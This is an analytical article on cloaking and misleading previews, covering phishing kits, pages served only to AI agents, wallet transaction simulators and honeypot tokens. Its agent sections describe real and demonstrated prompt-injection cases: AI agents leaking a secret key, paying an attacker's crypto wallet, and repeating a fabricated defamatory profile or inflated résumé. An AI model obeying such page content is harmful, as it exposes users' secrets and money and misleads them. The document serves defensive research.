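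*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that 46.1% blocked visitors by network address and 21.8% had no evasion. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025), which describes a crawler for cloaked sites, cites an earlier analysis that found cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 kits. The collections differ, so the two results do not show that cloaking declined, but in both, most kits included some form of it.

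Much of this cloaking is crude, however. Ousat and colleagues found nearly the same list of blocked addresses in 126 phishing kits, and little change in the methods over the years. Defenders can exploit this repetition. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) presents a system that sorts phishing pages by kit with 97% accuracy, so an analyst who has understood one page can apply the result to others from the same kit.

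### Pages meant for the agent

In all of these cases, the site shows a scanner a safe page and a person a harmful one. A site can also show people a safe page and an AI agent a harmful one. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, point out that in this version no person sees the harmful page. Someone who clicks on a cloaked search result ends up looking at the scam, but someone who sends an agent to read a page sees only the agent's answer. If they open the page themselves to check, they find nothing wrong.

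Two demonstrations in the autumn of 2025 showed that a website can attack agents through a page that ordinary visitors don't see. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, September 2025) describes an internal test site at the software company JFrog with a page of technical documentation for programmers. Ordinary visitors received the documentation. When the server identified an agent, it instead sent a page that required authentication first and requested a secret key stored on the user's machine. Zychlinski visited the site with the programming tool Cursor, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn, and reports that the attack succeeded with all three.

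This evidence covers one site, one tool and three models that newer ones have since replaced. It doesn't include a comparison with an uncloaked page containing the same request, which the models would quite possibly have complied with too. Cloaking hid the request from anyone who might have reported it, but did not make it more persuasive to the models.

The security company SPLX published its tests in October 2025. For the first, described in *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack*, it built a website for an invented designer from Portland, Oregon, called Zerphina Quortane. The site showed people an ordinary portfolio, but it gave visitors that identified themselves as AI tools a profile that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed invented failures. SPLX reports that Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, and other AI tools repeated the false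 profile, and that neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity, an AI search service, detected the inconsistency.

In the second test, SPLX wrote a job posting and five résumés, each on its own page, and asked Atlas to score the candidates. The page for one candidate, Natalie Carter, showed AI visitors an inflated résumé, and she came first with 88 points out of 100. When the model was given the résumés as people saw them, she came last with 26.

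In that comparison, SPLX changed how the model got the résumés as well as what one of them said. The model read the human versions from downloaded files and the others from the web. But the other four candidates received the same scores both times (78, 38, 34 and 27), so the different résumé almost certainly caused the change. The test was still only a single ranking of five invented people. Atlas also did not obviously malfunction, since a human recruiter who saw only the inflated résumé might have ranked her first too.

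### Has anyone seen it outside a demonstration?

Reports of attacks on AI agents often group cloaking with a simpler technique, hiding text in a page that everyone receives. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes two real campaigns of the simpler kind that the security company Zscaler found. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and, in parts of the page that browsers do not display, told agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested the sites on an agent running each of 26 models in turn, and four made the payment.

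A person would not notice text hidden in a page, but a scanner that downloads the page gets it along with everything else. Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* also distinguishes this from sending agents a different page. The difference determines which defence can work, because closer reading can reveal hidden text but can't help if the site never sends the scanner the poisoned page.

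The clearest case of real cloaking against AI tools involves *Time* magazine. In August 2026, the software developer Schmalbach reported in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* that the magazine sent AI crawlers a stripped-down text copy of its articles containing advertisements that no human reader would see. The Register, a technology news site, independently reproduced the finding. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* named Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute among the first buyers. According to MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*, the ads are meant to shape what AI assistants say about brands.

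*Time* labels the advertisements as advertising, but Fast Company Middle East notes that an assistant may leave the label out of its answer, since no settled standard requires AI systems to include it. Although this is commerce rather than theft, it uses the same mechanism that SPLX demonstrated, and a person reading the answer is no more likely to notice it.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for other cases among the 10,000 most popular domains on a public ranking, which yielded 4,705 distinct sites that they could measure. They requested up to three pages from each site under 15 different names and also from an ordinary Chrome browser. When they used the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, 74% of the sites returned the same page as they did to the browser, 21% refused the request and 5% returned a different page.

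Most of those different pages had nothing to do with AI. An invented research robot, which no site had reason to favour or dislike, also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites. The researchers could therefore attribute between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points to an AI name, depending on the name. They read the suspicious passages by hand and found four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two served documentation for programming agents, and one served a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, served a bank's sponsored text, and Chen and colleagues match it to the incident that Schmalbach reported. They also mention a defamatory biography among the known cases, but it is about SPLX's fictional designer.

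By late 2026, AI-targeted cloaking existed outside demonstrations, but it was rare on popular sites, and the documented example was advertising. The survey does not show how often criminals use it, because a site built to rob agents would probably not be among the most visited and might stay online for only a few days. The researchers also could not send requests from a real AI company's addresses, so a site that reserved a different page for genuine agents would have shown the researchers the harmless one.

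### The Bybit theft

An attacker can also identify the victim instead of the inspectors. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record at that time. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction, and the signers reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, the maker of the wallet software.

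Sygnia and Verichains, two security companies that investigated the theft for Bybit, found that attackers had altered a script on Safe's website two days before it happened. The script checked whether a transaction came from Bybit's wallet or from one other, which the investigators thought the attackers had used for testing. If it did, the script swapped in a different transaction at the moment of signing, while the page still showed the routine transfer that the signers expected. The script did nothing for other customers. Two minutes after the fraudulent transaction went through, the attackers replaced the script with a clean one.

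Anyone who tested the website with their own wallet, even on the day of the theft, would have found that it worked properly. But unlike a cloaking server, this one sent everyone the same altered file, so comparing that file with the version Safe's developers wrote would have exposed the change. Investigators later recovered copies of the altered file from the signers' browsers and from a public web archive.

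An independent transaction simulation could have helped if it had run the data the signers were about to sign. Simulating the transfer displayed on the page would have shown nothing wrong, because that transfer was harmless. The simulation would also have had to run in software separate from the page, since a script that can alter a page can also falsify a preview shown there.

Even a preview of the substituted transaction would have needed careful reading, because that transaction took no money. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers, who then emptied the wallet in further transactions. A preview that listed only changes in balance would have shown no loss, though the absence of the expected transfer would have been a warning. A preview that listed every change to the wallet's stored values would have shown that the wallet was about to get a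 new controlling program, which no routine transfer requires.

### Fetching several copies and comparing them

The standard way to detect cloaking is to compare the page a browser receives with the page a crawler receives. *Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages* (2006), a report of a conference talk, already notes that a detector needs both. Deciding which differences count is hard, because headlines rotate, advertisements change and shops test prices. When Chen and colleagues compared two copies fetched by identical browsers, they found a difference on 7.2% of sites. The same comparison gave 7.7% to 8.9% for the AI names, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have mistaken many ordinary differences for cloaking.

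Their remedy was to measure how much the page changes by itself. They fetched it with a browser before and after the agent's visit, which gives two browser copies, *B*₁ and *B*₂, and the agent's copy *A*. The distance *δ* between two copies is 0 if they contain the same five-word sequences and 1 if they share none. The agent's copy then gets the score

Δ = min[*δ*(*B*₁, *A*), *δ*(*B*₂, *A*)] − *δ*(*B*₁, *B*₂).

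Suppose the two browser copies differ by 0.10 because of rotating headlines. If the agent's copy differs from the nearer of them by 0.12, the score is 0.02 and the page probably just changes often. If it differs by 0.60, the score is 0.50 and the site has served the agent different content. The researchers set the threshold at 0.05 and used a second test for added text. As a control, they made a third browser visit at a random moment, which the method flagged on 0.9% of sites. In a separate trial, the method found 97% of the changes they had planted.

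That is good enough for a survey, but an agent about to spend money needs a more specific test, as the kettle example shows. A shop page of 500 words contains 496 five-word sequences. If the price in the middle changes from $35 to $55, five of them change and *δ* is about 0.02, well below the threshold. The second test could also miss a short line with the new total, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a changed price. An agent should compare the price, the seller and the account that receives the payment separately.

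Comparison also takes time and adds traffic. The survey sent 18 requests for each page over about a minute, although checking a single agent's view would need only four. Invernizzi and colleagues found that they could drop some of their eleven profiles without much harm, but below a certain minimum the share of missed cases doubled. Some of their false alarms were ordinary page updates that looked like cloaking because the copies came from different times.

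The copies also have to be fetched with the right software. The blog API Evangelist (2026) tested *Time*'s site with one common download tool, found that requests under three AI names appeared to be blocked, and based a theory about the magazine's strategy on that result. When a different program sent requests under the same names, it received the page with the advertisements. The blog could not find the reason in the requests and withdrew the theory.

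### Blending in or proving who is asking

A scanner can also imitate the people it protects. Zhang and colleagues advise blocklist operators to use crawlers that behave like human visitors and support the same browser features. *PhishParrot* has a language model choose the crawler's settings for each suspicious address, so that the crawler resembles the site's likely victims. The disguise needs continual upkeep, because a scanner's network addresses lose their value once phishers learn them. One of the crawler-blocklist services that Invernizzi and colleagues studied invited its customers to report every visitor, so that it could spot new crawlers quickly.

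Zychlinski recommends similar camouflage for agents, and agents already have another reason to use it. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 61% of the refusals a program received under an AI name disappeared when it identified itself as Chrome. But site owners can have fair reasons to treat automated visitors differently, such as the load they cause, and a disguised agent takes that choice away. The disguise is easy to defend for a security scanner visiting a suspected phishing site, but much harder to defend for millions of shopping agents.

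The web industry is moving in the opposite direction, towards agents that prove who they are. Under the proposals, an agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site verifies the signature with a matching public key. Sites already verify some agents by their network addresses, which makes a large difference to access. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real page fetcher request 180 pages that had been denied to their imitation of it. The real fetcher received 77% of them, so most of these sites were blocking possible impostors rather than the agent itself.

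A signature identifies the agent making a request, but it doesn't guarantee that the site will return the page a person would get. It may even make cloaking more precise. A site that now guesses which visitors are agents, and sometimes shows the wrong page to a person who could complain, would know for certain. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now also act on one account behind a shared agent through a scrambled user identifier. This lets a site block one abusive customer without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. In principle, it also lets a site show a bad page to only one customer, and a test from any other account would then find nothing, as at Bybit.

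Signed identity also prevents outside auditors from seeing the page an agent gets, because nobody else can produce the agent's signature. The companies that run the agents would have to compare pages themselves by fetching some again as an ordinary browser and flagging text that appears only in the agent's copy. Chen and colleagues recommend this to AI search services. On balance, signatures still seem worth having, since an agent that only announces its name is already easy to single out, and sites refuse it as well. But signatures make the second fetch more necessary.

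### Checking the copy that the agent will use

A separate scanner may receive a different page from the one the agent receives. It is safer to fetch the page once, examine that copy and give the same copy to the agent. Cloaking then fails because the site cannot send one page for inspection and another to the agent. This approach also covers text hidden in a page that everybody receives, provided the examination includes the parts a browser would not display.

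In 2016, Invernizzi and colleagues proposed a variant for search engines. The crawler would attach a short summary of the page it saw to each search result, and the user's browser would compare the summary with the page that arrived. The search engine would no longer need dozens of disguises, since every user would supply the second view. They noted that news pages change so often that an old summary would raise false alarms, that a small malicious change might stay within the normal range, and that a version in which browsers report back to a central service raises privacy concerns.

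Examining the agent's own copy of every page delays the agent and makes it depend on the examiner's judgement. SPLX's inflated résumé contained no hidden command and nothing that looked like an attack, so an examiner with only that copy would have passed it. The examiner could have found the problem only by comparing the résumé with the version shown to humans or with some other record of the candidate's career. Comparison also helped in Zscaler's tests. Two models accepted a fake copy of a cryptocurrency service's website as genuine, but Mascellino reports that none did when they had the real site to compare it with.

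Zychlinski also suggests limiting the damage by having a model with few privileges read the web and pass only structured data to the planning model. If a page demands a secret key, the model reading it won't have one to reveal.

These measures protect an agent that only reads pages. To buy something, an agent also has to send requests to the shop's server, which composes a new answer to each one. An agent buying a kettle can examine everything in its copy of the payment page, including hidden text, but the copy doesn't show what the server will do with the request sent when the agent presses the button.

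## Smart contracts that recognise a simulated transaction

Unlike the code and data on a shop's server, a blockchain's smart contracts and the values they store are public. A wallet can therefore preview a transaction by running the same program on the same data before its user signs. Such a preview is usually more reliable than a look at a web page. But in 2023 the wallet company Zengo examined the previews in several leading products and found that a contract could distinguish almost all of them from real transactions.

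### How a wallet makes a preview

When someone uses a blockchain application, its website creates a transaction and passes it to the user's wallet for signing. The transaction names a contract, one of the contract's functions and the function's inputs. Zengo's *Web3 Transaction Simulation White Paper* (2025) points out that it is very hard to work out the result of an arbitrary program by analysing it, but fairly easy to run it and see the result.

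A simulator starts from a copy of the ledger's state, normally as of the latest block, the most recent batch of transactions on the chain. The state includes account balances and the contracts' code and stored values. The simulator then runs the call on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the software that executes contracts on Ethereum and compatible networks. Ethereum's *eth_simulateV1* documents a standard method for running a series of calls, each starting from the state the previous one left, without creating a transaction on the chain. The method skips the signature check, so a wallet can use it before the user has signed.

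Next, the simulator works out what changed. By convention, contracts record an event, a kind of log entry, when they move tokens or give somebody permission to move them, and most simulators read these events. The wallet then shows the user the result. Rabby, for example, lists the tokens that will leave the account and those that should arrive, so if a website invites a user to "claim" a reward, the user can see that the transaction sends tokens away instead. If Rabby finds a risk, it disables the signing button until the user dismisses the warnings.

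A preview that relies on events can miss some information. Tokens older than the standard events need special handling, and a malicious contract can record transfers that never took place. *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (2025) describes simulators that compute the changes to the chain's state, which leaves less room for false events. A simulated preview also can't cover a message that the user signs now and somebody else submits later, because there is no transaction to run yet.

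Zengo still considers simulation mandatory for a modern wallet, because much of the danger comes from fake or hacked websites that propose harmful transactions with legitimate contracts. In the BadgerDAO theft, attackers altered an application's website and stole $120 million. Legitimate contracts are not designed to hide such losses, so the preview can reveal them. A malicious contract usually has no access to the user's money at first, so its author has to persuade the user to send some, and can use a false preview to do it.

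### Details of a block that does not exist

A contract can read values that the copied ledger doesn't supply, including details of the block that contains the transaction, such as who produced it, and details of the transaction itself, such as the fee. During a preview that block does not exist yet, so the simulator has to make some of these values up. They belong to the context *c* in *f*(*a*, *s*, *c*), so a preview can start from exactly the right state and still be wrong.

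Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions* explains how the invented values allowed contracts to detect a simulation. Many different values would have been valid, so developers took a shortcut and used a constant. For example, some simulators left the address of the block's producer blank. A real block had a producer, so a blank address showed that the contract was running in a simulation. Zengo called this a red pill attack, after the checks malware uses to detect a virtual machine.

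Contracts have far fewer ways to detect a rehearsal than malware. A contract cannot time its own operations or contact an outside server, because many computers have to run it and reach identical results. In the EVM, it can read only the ledger's state and a limited set of values about the block and the transaction. Zengo's researchers could therefore check every instruction in Ethereum's main contract language for risky ones, and a simulator's developers can do the same to correct them. Garfinkel and colleagues' case against an undetectable virtual machine rests largely on timing, so it doesn't apply to contracts.

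### Thirty dollars for ten cents

Zengo demonstrated the flaw on Coinbase Wallet, using a contract on the Polygon network, whose currency was then MATIC. The preview showed that a user who sent 0.1 MATIC (about ten cents) would receive 0.016 WETH (about $30 of a token that represents ether). In the real transaction, the contract kept the MATIC and sent nothing back. Zengo concluded that users would have been better off without this simulation, because it helped the contract's author persuade them to pay.

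Almost every product that Zengo inspected was vulnerable to at least one variant. TechTarget's *ZenGo finds transaction simulation flaw in Coinbase, others* lists Coinbase Wallet, Rabby, Blowfish, Pocket Universe, Fire and an extension that Zengo did not identify. Most vendors fixed their simulators quickly, and several paid bounties for reporting the flaw. Zengo later published a contract that developers can use to test their own simulators.

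Zengo sells a wallet that competes with some of these products, but the patches and bounties are good evidence that the flaw was real. Tal Be'ery, who led the research, told TechTarget that Zengo had found no attacks of this kind in the wild, although someone contacted the company after publication and said they might have seen one.

### Ten simulators, tested two years later

*Wallet Probe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) is the fullest test of wallet previews since then. It examined 39 popular browser extensions with 110 million monthly users in total, including 34 wallets and five tools that check a transaction before it reaches the wallet. Most of the extensions keep their code private, so the researchers' software, WalletProbe, tested them from the outside by submitting transactions and reading the text in screenshots. To test a simulator, it compared the preview with what the same transaction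 had done on the chain.

Ten of the 39 extensions offered simulation, and all ten were exposed to transactions that depend on an earlier one in the same block. The simulator runs the user's transaction by itself, but in the real block, other transactions may come first and change the values it depends on.

Suppose an exchange contract holds 100 ether and 200,000 tokens, and sets prices to keep the product of the two amounts at 20 million. A user who pays 1 ether should receive 200,000 − 20,000,000/101, or about 1,980 tokens, and the preview shows that number. If someone else spends 10 ether on tokens before the user's transaction runs, the contract holds 110 ether and about 181,818 tokens, and the user's 1 ether buys only about 1,638. An attacker who sees the user's pending transaction can deliberately buy first, which traders call front-running, but an unrelated purchase has the same effect.

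This is state drift, so better block details would not help. Hu and colleagues call the problem an inherent limitation of simulators and suggest that wallets warn users about contracts prone to front-running. The warning could be based on a blacklist or a tool that tests contracts automatically.

Ordinary activity on a blockchain also changes the results of rehearsals. In *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, Heimbach and Babel (2026) reran transactions from September 2025 on progressively older states of the chain and compared the estimates of gas, Ethereum's unit for the work a transaction requires. The estimate varied between nearby states for 13.9% of transactions on Ethereum and 46.0% on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum that adds a block about every two seconds rather than every twelve.

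These figures show that the state behind a simulation often changes in ways that affect the transaction, especially in trading and other financial applications. They don't measure how often previews are misleading, because a transaction can use more gas and still pay the user the same amount, or use the same gas and pay less. Some newer networks widen the gap between simulation and execution by design. Heimbach and Babel describe systems, such as Monad, that agree on the order of transactions before computing their results, so the outcome of the last few blocks is still unknown when a user submits a transaction.

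### Twenty-six suspicious contracts

Of the ten simulators, only MetaMask's and Rabby's were vulnerable to contracts that read unpredictable values. Both wallets filled in some of these values with fixed placeholders, and Hu and colleagues found seven values that a contract could exploit. The other eight extensions showed no preview for transactions involving such values.

Rabby had also been on the list of vulnerable products in 2023. Its earlier repair may have been incomplete, or a later change may have undone it. Either way, a simulator that passed a test once can fail a later one, so its developers need to repeat the test. They need to do this for every network they support, because the placeholders that Hu and colleagues describe differed between Ethereum's main network and a test network.

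To find out whether anyone used the technique, the researchers scanned contracts deployed between January and November 2024. They analysed the code without running it, looking for contracts that used an unpredictable value to choose between two courses of action, at least one of which moved money or called another contract. They found 26 and report that, on average, "each of them are involved in 107.58 transactions ...".

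That sentence can mean $60,000 for all 26 contracts or $60,000 for each, which would total $1.56 million. The contracts took part in about 2,800 transactions, so the average loss per transaction is about $21 on the first reading and about $560 on the second. Both totals are much smaller than another in the same work, which found that contracts that only gave a harmful function a pleasant name, such as one promising a reward, took more than $15.5 million in 36,019 transactions. That count covers a longer period, but it suggests that thieves could steal large sums without deceiving a simulator.

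The scan could not show that any of the 26 contracts had produced a misleading preview. The blockchain records the transaction but not which wallet the victim used or what it displayed, and some victims may have had no preview. The suspicious pattern also doesn't prove bad intent, since an honest contract can make a payment depend on a detail of the block. However, the scan covered only eleven months and one code pattern, so it would have missed contracts that achieved the same effect another way. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that blockchain data cannot fully capture off-chain activity, which makes losses hard to estimate. The 26 contracts are reasonable evidence that the technique was being used outside research, but weak evidence of how much money people lost to it.

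### Realistic values, or no preview

Simulators can replace their placeholders with values that a real block might have. Zengo recommended using the fee the user has chosen and the producer of the previous block, since the same producer sometimes makes two blocks in a row. Tenderly, which sells simulations, says in *How to Protect Wallet Users From the Red Pill Attack* that its simulator takes all such values from the chain and lets a wallet change them.

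This repair removes an obvious sign of a rehearsal, takes little effort and lets users keep their previews, so there is little reason not to make it. But the plausible values are still guesses, because the simulator doesn't know who will produce the next block or what random number it will contain. If the contract's result depends on either, the preview can show the user a gain that the live run does not deliver, even if the contract never detected the simulation.

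A wallet can also withhold the preview when the result depends on a value it cannot predict. Hu and colleagues recommended this, and MetaMask and Rabby both adopted it after the researchers reported the problem. The wallet must first detect the dependence, which it can do by analysing the contract's code.

The drawback is that users lose previews for some legitimate contracts, which Hu and colleagues concede makes the wallets less pleasant to use. This can also create a new risk if people get used to signing without a preview. The risk is easier to address for an AI agent than for a person, because the agent's operator can set it to stop or ask the user when a preview is missing, rather than treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the transaction is safe.

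A simulator could run the same transaction several times with different plausible values and compare the results, rather than guessing once or showing nothing. Ethereum's standard method already lets the caller set details of the block for each run. If the user gains $30 in one run and loses ten cents in another, the result depends on those values, and the wallet can show the range or withhold the preview. Matching results show only that the outcome is the same under the conditions tested, as with fetching several copies of a web page.

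MetaMask also adds a post-condition by default when a user of its smart accounts deals with an untrusted contract.

### Accounts that check their own transactions

Ethereum developers have gone further for accounts that are themselves smart contracts, forbidding their code to read unpredictable values. A secret key controls an ordinary account, and a computer on the network can check a transaction from it using the signature, a counter and the balance. *ERC-4337* is an Ethereum standard for accounts whose own code decides whether a request is valid. Such an account can, for example, require two signatures or let an owner who has lost a key recover access.

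*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) discusses these accounts as a way for AI agents to act on a blockchain. It warns that they are not automatically safe, because their flexibility leaves more room for mistakes. It recommends combining them with careful limits, previews and a way to recover.

Under ERC-4337, the user or agent sends a request to a bundler, a service that packs several requests into one transaction. The account's code first validates the request, which includes checking the signature and arranging the fee, and then executes the requested action. The bundler simulates the validation beforehand to make sure it will get paid.

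In this case a misleading simulation hurts the bundler. If a request passes the simulation but fails validation on the chain, the bundler's work is wasted. An attacker could send thousands of such requests and leave the bundler no time for legitimate ones. The bundler could avoid some of this by simulating each request in full, but an attacker could then waste its time with long computations that fail at the end.

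*ERC-7562* (Weiss, Tirosh and colleagues, 2023) proposes rules to prevent this. They were still under review in December 2026. Validation code may not read the environment, meaning information outside the contracts' code and storage, such as details of the block. Otherwise a request valid only at one moment could pass the simulation and then fail every time on the chain. The bundler traces the validation, recording what the code does, and drops any request that breaks the rules. It no longer has to invent convincing values for the environment, because the code isn't allowed to read them.

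When a request needs a time limit, ERC-4337 has the account's code return the earliest and latest times at which the request is valid, rather than read the clock itself. The bundler can then take the time limit into account, and it drops a request that is about to expire.

### Limits on shared state

The rules also reduce state drift. Validation code may use the account's own storage and entries tied to that account in certain other contracts, but needs special permission for most other data. This restriction keeps one change on the ledger from invalidating many waiting requests at once. Weiss and colleagues put the cheapest such change at 5,000 gas, so an attack that needs a separate change for each of 2,000 requests in a block would cost 10 million gas, which they consider prohibitive.

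Contracts that serve many accounts, such as one that pays other people's fees, need access to more data. They can get it if their operators lock up a deposit. Weiss and colleagues recommend roughly $1,000. These contracts can still detect that a bundler is checking a whole bundle and make the bundle fail. Bundlers therefore validate each request when it arrives and again before choosing it for a bundle, then check the complete bundle before sending it.

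They also keep score. Let *s* be the number of valid requests that a bundler has received for one of these shared contracts, and *i* the number that later reached the chain. The bundler bans the contract when

⌊*s*/10⌋ > *i* + 50,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If none of a contract's requests ever reached the chain, the ban would come with the 510th. Both counts shrink by one twenty-fourth every hour, so old failures gradually stop mattering, and a contract that makes a bundle fail after passing the second check gets an immediate ban. The deposit matters because an attacker would otherwise replace each banned contract with a new one at almost no cost.

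This score identifies a contract whose requests pass the check and then fail, even if nobody knows how the contract distinguishes simulation from real execution. A bundler can learn from such failures because it handles many requests and loses little on each failure, whereas the owner of a single account may lose everything in the first one.

These checks take computing power. *Exploring the Power Consumption of ERC-4337 Bundling on Server Infrastructure* (2026) notes that a bundler must simulate validation whether or not it also traces the code for forbidden behaviour, and that complicated validation code may increase the bundler's power consumption.

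### Why ordinary contract calls remain outside the rules

Weiss and colleagues place no restrictions on execution, the action that follows validation, and Ethereum's standard requires bundlers to simulate only the validation part of each request. That part checks whether the account approves the request and whether somebody will pay the fee, which the code can do with very little data.

Many useful contracts need the information that validation code must not read. An auction has to check whether bidding has ended, a loan has to charge interest for the time elapsed, and an exchange has to read amounts that change with every trade. A wallet that applied the validation rules to whole transactions would refuse all three, along with much of what people use blockchains for.

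The rules were also not meant to protect the user's money. A request that empties the account is valid if the account approves it and the fee is covered. If a hostile website persuades an agent to send such a request, the bundler can follow every rule and still submit it to the chain. The agent therefore still needs a preview of what the request will do, and the simulator again has to fill in the details of a block that does not exist.

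## Smart contracts that change after the preview

A preview can mislead even if the simulator fills in every detail of the next block correctly, because the transaction runs later. In between, other transactions can change the values a contract stores. This is called state drift.

The user's signature doesn't prevent this. It fixes the call and the amount of ether to send, but the contract's behavior also depends on the stored values at the time of the live run. The Unix program that checked a file's name before writing to it had the same weakness.

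### Thirty seconds between the change and the signature

In January 2025, Scam Sniffer reported a theft of 143.45 ether (about $460,895) that exploited the delay between previewing a transaction and signing it. A phishing site invited the victim to claim some ether, and the wallet's preview showed a tiny gain. The site's operators then changed the contract's state. About 30 seconds later, the victim signed the transaction, and the same "Claim" function emptied the wallet.

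Ethereum usually adds a block every 12 seconds, so the preview was at least two blocks out of date by then. The changed values were already on the public chain, where the wallet could have read them.

Scam Sniffer doesn't explain how a claim could cost the victim the whole balance. On Ethereum, a contract cannot take ether from an ordinary account and can keep only what a transaction sends it. The victim's transaction therefore probably sent the balance to the contract, and the preview showed only the net result after the contract had returned it. The amount sent is part of what the user signs, so no later change to the contract can increase it. An agent should check that amount separately, and should not send its balance to an unknown contract to collect a gift, however good the preview looks. Tokens need a further check, because a contract that already has permission to move them can take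 them even if the transaction sends none.

Users of Solana, another blockchain with smart contracts, have faced misleading previews too. In *Phantom enhances anti-spoofing transaction security using Lighthouse Protocol*, Berger describes "simulation spoofing", in which a harmful transaction looks safe when a wallet previews it. Phantom makes a Solana wallet and was announcing its own remedy, so the article is better evidence that wallet makers took the threat seriously than of how much money people lost.

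### Tokens that people can buy but not sell

A preview can also show a transaction correctly and still miss the harm. On a decentralised exchange, anyone can create a token and a pool, a contract that holds the token alongside a valuable currency and swaps one for the other. Ordinary buyers can buy a honeypot token but not sell it. The preview of the purchase correctly shows ether leaving the account and tokens arriving. This is delayed harm, because the buyer discovers the problem only when trying to sell, after the rehearsal has ended.

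Gan, Wang and Lin (2023), in *Why Trick Me*, list both trading bots and ordinary traders as targets of these traps. An early trap, Salmonella, targeted bots that buy just before someone else's purchase and sell just after it. The token delivered only a tenth of the amount traded, but its event log recorded the full amount. A bot that relied on the log would have treated the trade as successful.

Gan and colleagues tested 10,000 pools chosen at random from more than 200,000 on the exchange Uniswap and found 8,443 of them abnormal. In 5,104 pools buyers could not sell, and in 5,083 somebody could remove tokens from buyers without their permission. Many pools had more than one kind of trap. The total counts unused and busy pools equally, so it does not show what share of trades was affected. Some of the pools counted as abnormal may hold honest tokens, since the method cannot tell a malicious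 blocklist from a legitimate one, such as that of the dollar-backed token USDC.

A simple simulation that buys a token and sells it at once misses traps that start later. To catch them, Gan and colleagues tracked each token's buyers and simulated sales from their addresses in successive blocks. This method finds a delayed trap only after its owner has switched it on, and finds some kinds only after they have trapped a buyer. It could warn later buyers, but not the first, who has already paid for the token.

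### Buying, waiting and selling in a simulation

*Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,677 operations that 83 Telegram channels advertised as pump-and-dumps between May 2021 and January 2025. Nearly all took place on BNB Smart Chain, a network compatible with Ethereum. In a pump-and-dump, a group buys a cheap asset together, drives up the price and sells to latecomers. In most of these operations, however, the channels' subscribers could not sell.

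In October 2022, for example, one channel promoted a token called VAULT. Its creator had authorised four associated addresses to trade it and made 30 trades so that it would look sellable. After the announcement, 33 other addresses paid about $1,589 in total and received no tokens. The channel then posted a chart advertising a 2,000% rise.

VAULT's trading history included successful sales, but a simulated purchase from an ordinary address would have shown that no tokens arrived. A simulation from one of the authorised addresses would have shown nothing wrong, so an agent should simulate the purchase from the address it will use for the live one.

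Cernera and colleagues built a checker called HoneyCheck to find these tokens. It copies the chain at a chosen block and gives a test account some currency. It calculates how many tokens a purchase should bring, makes the purchase, and compares the number received. It then gives the exchange permission to move the tokens, advances the copied chain by a chosen amount of time, and tries to sell them all.

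A contract can block a sale or take nearly all the proceeds as a fee. If the pool should pay *E* and the seller receives *A*, the fee is (*E* − *A*)/*E*. A sale that should return $10 but returns 50 cents has a fee of 95%. HoneyCheck treats a fee above 90% on either the purchase or the sale as a trap.

The researchers tested each token as it stood at the first block after its announcement. They kept the simulated purchases small, usually 0.1% of the money in the pool, because some legitimate tokens limit large trades. When the checker tried to sell immediately, it could not complete the trade for 1,095 of the 2,121 tokens. A one-second wait exposed 62 more, a five-second wait 187 and a ten-second wait 191. Longer waits, up to ten minutes, exposed no others.

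| What the simulation found | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Sale fails immediately | 983 | 1,902 |
| Sale works at first but fails after a wait | 191 | 273 |
| Owner cannot give permission to sell | 112 | 120 |
| Fee above 90% on the purchase | 180 | 288 |
| Fee above 90% on the sale | 26 | 46 |
| All honeypot tokens | 1,492 | 2,629 |

The 2,629 operations made up 71.5% of the total. Only about a tenth of them used a delay, so even an immediate simulated sale would have exposed most of the traps.

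Simulating a delay is much faster here than in a malware sandbox. A smart contract does nothing between transactions, so the simulator can move the clock forward ten minutes without waiting. Developers of such checks therefore have little reason to stop at ten seconds, which was enough for the tokens in this collection but may not be enough for later ones.

Moving the clock forward reveals restrictions that start automatically, but not those the token's owner chooses to add later. An owner can wait for a purchase and then send another transaction that stops the buyer from selling. No such transaction appears on the copied chain, however far the simulator advances it. This is another case of state drift, and Cernera and colleagues acknowledge that their checker misses it. They argue that blocking buyers one by one is more costly and harder to do on a large scale.

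### The operations that passed

HoneyCheck did not flag the other 1,048 operations, which involved 629 tokens. This means a new account could have bought a small amount at the time of the announcement and sold it after any of the tested delays, if nobody changed the contract in the meantime. Most of these tokens were probably not honeypots. Their median trading life was 211 days, compared with one day for the flagged tokens, so many seem to have existed well before the schemes.

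The checker also did well on tokens from other sources. It flagged 90.2% of 1,859 tokens that earlier researchers had labelled as honeypots, and none of 967 from a list reviewed by the exchange PancakeSwap. Some of the 183 labelled tokens it missed contained a function that could restrict trading but had never been used, so whether they count as misses depends on the definition of a honeypot.

But a token that people can sell may still be a bad purchase. In the unflagged operations, 86.6% of the addresses that bought after the announcement lost money, about $22.4 million altogether. Outside buyers who lost money on honeypots lost about $7.2 million. An agent that treated HoneyCheck's result as a recommendation to buy could have bought into the schemes with the larger total losses.

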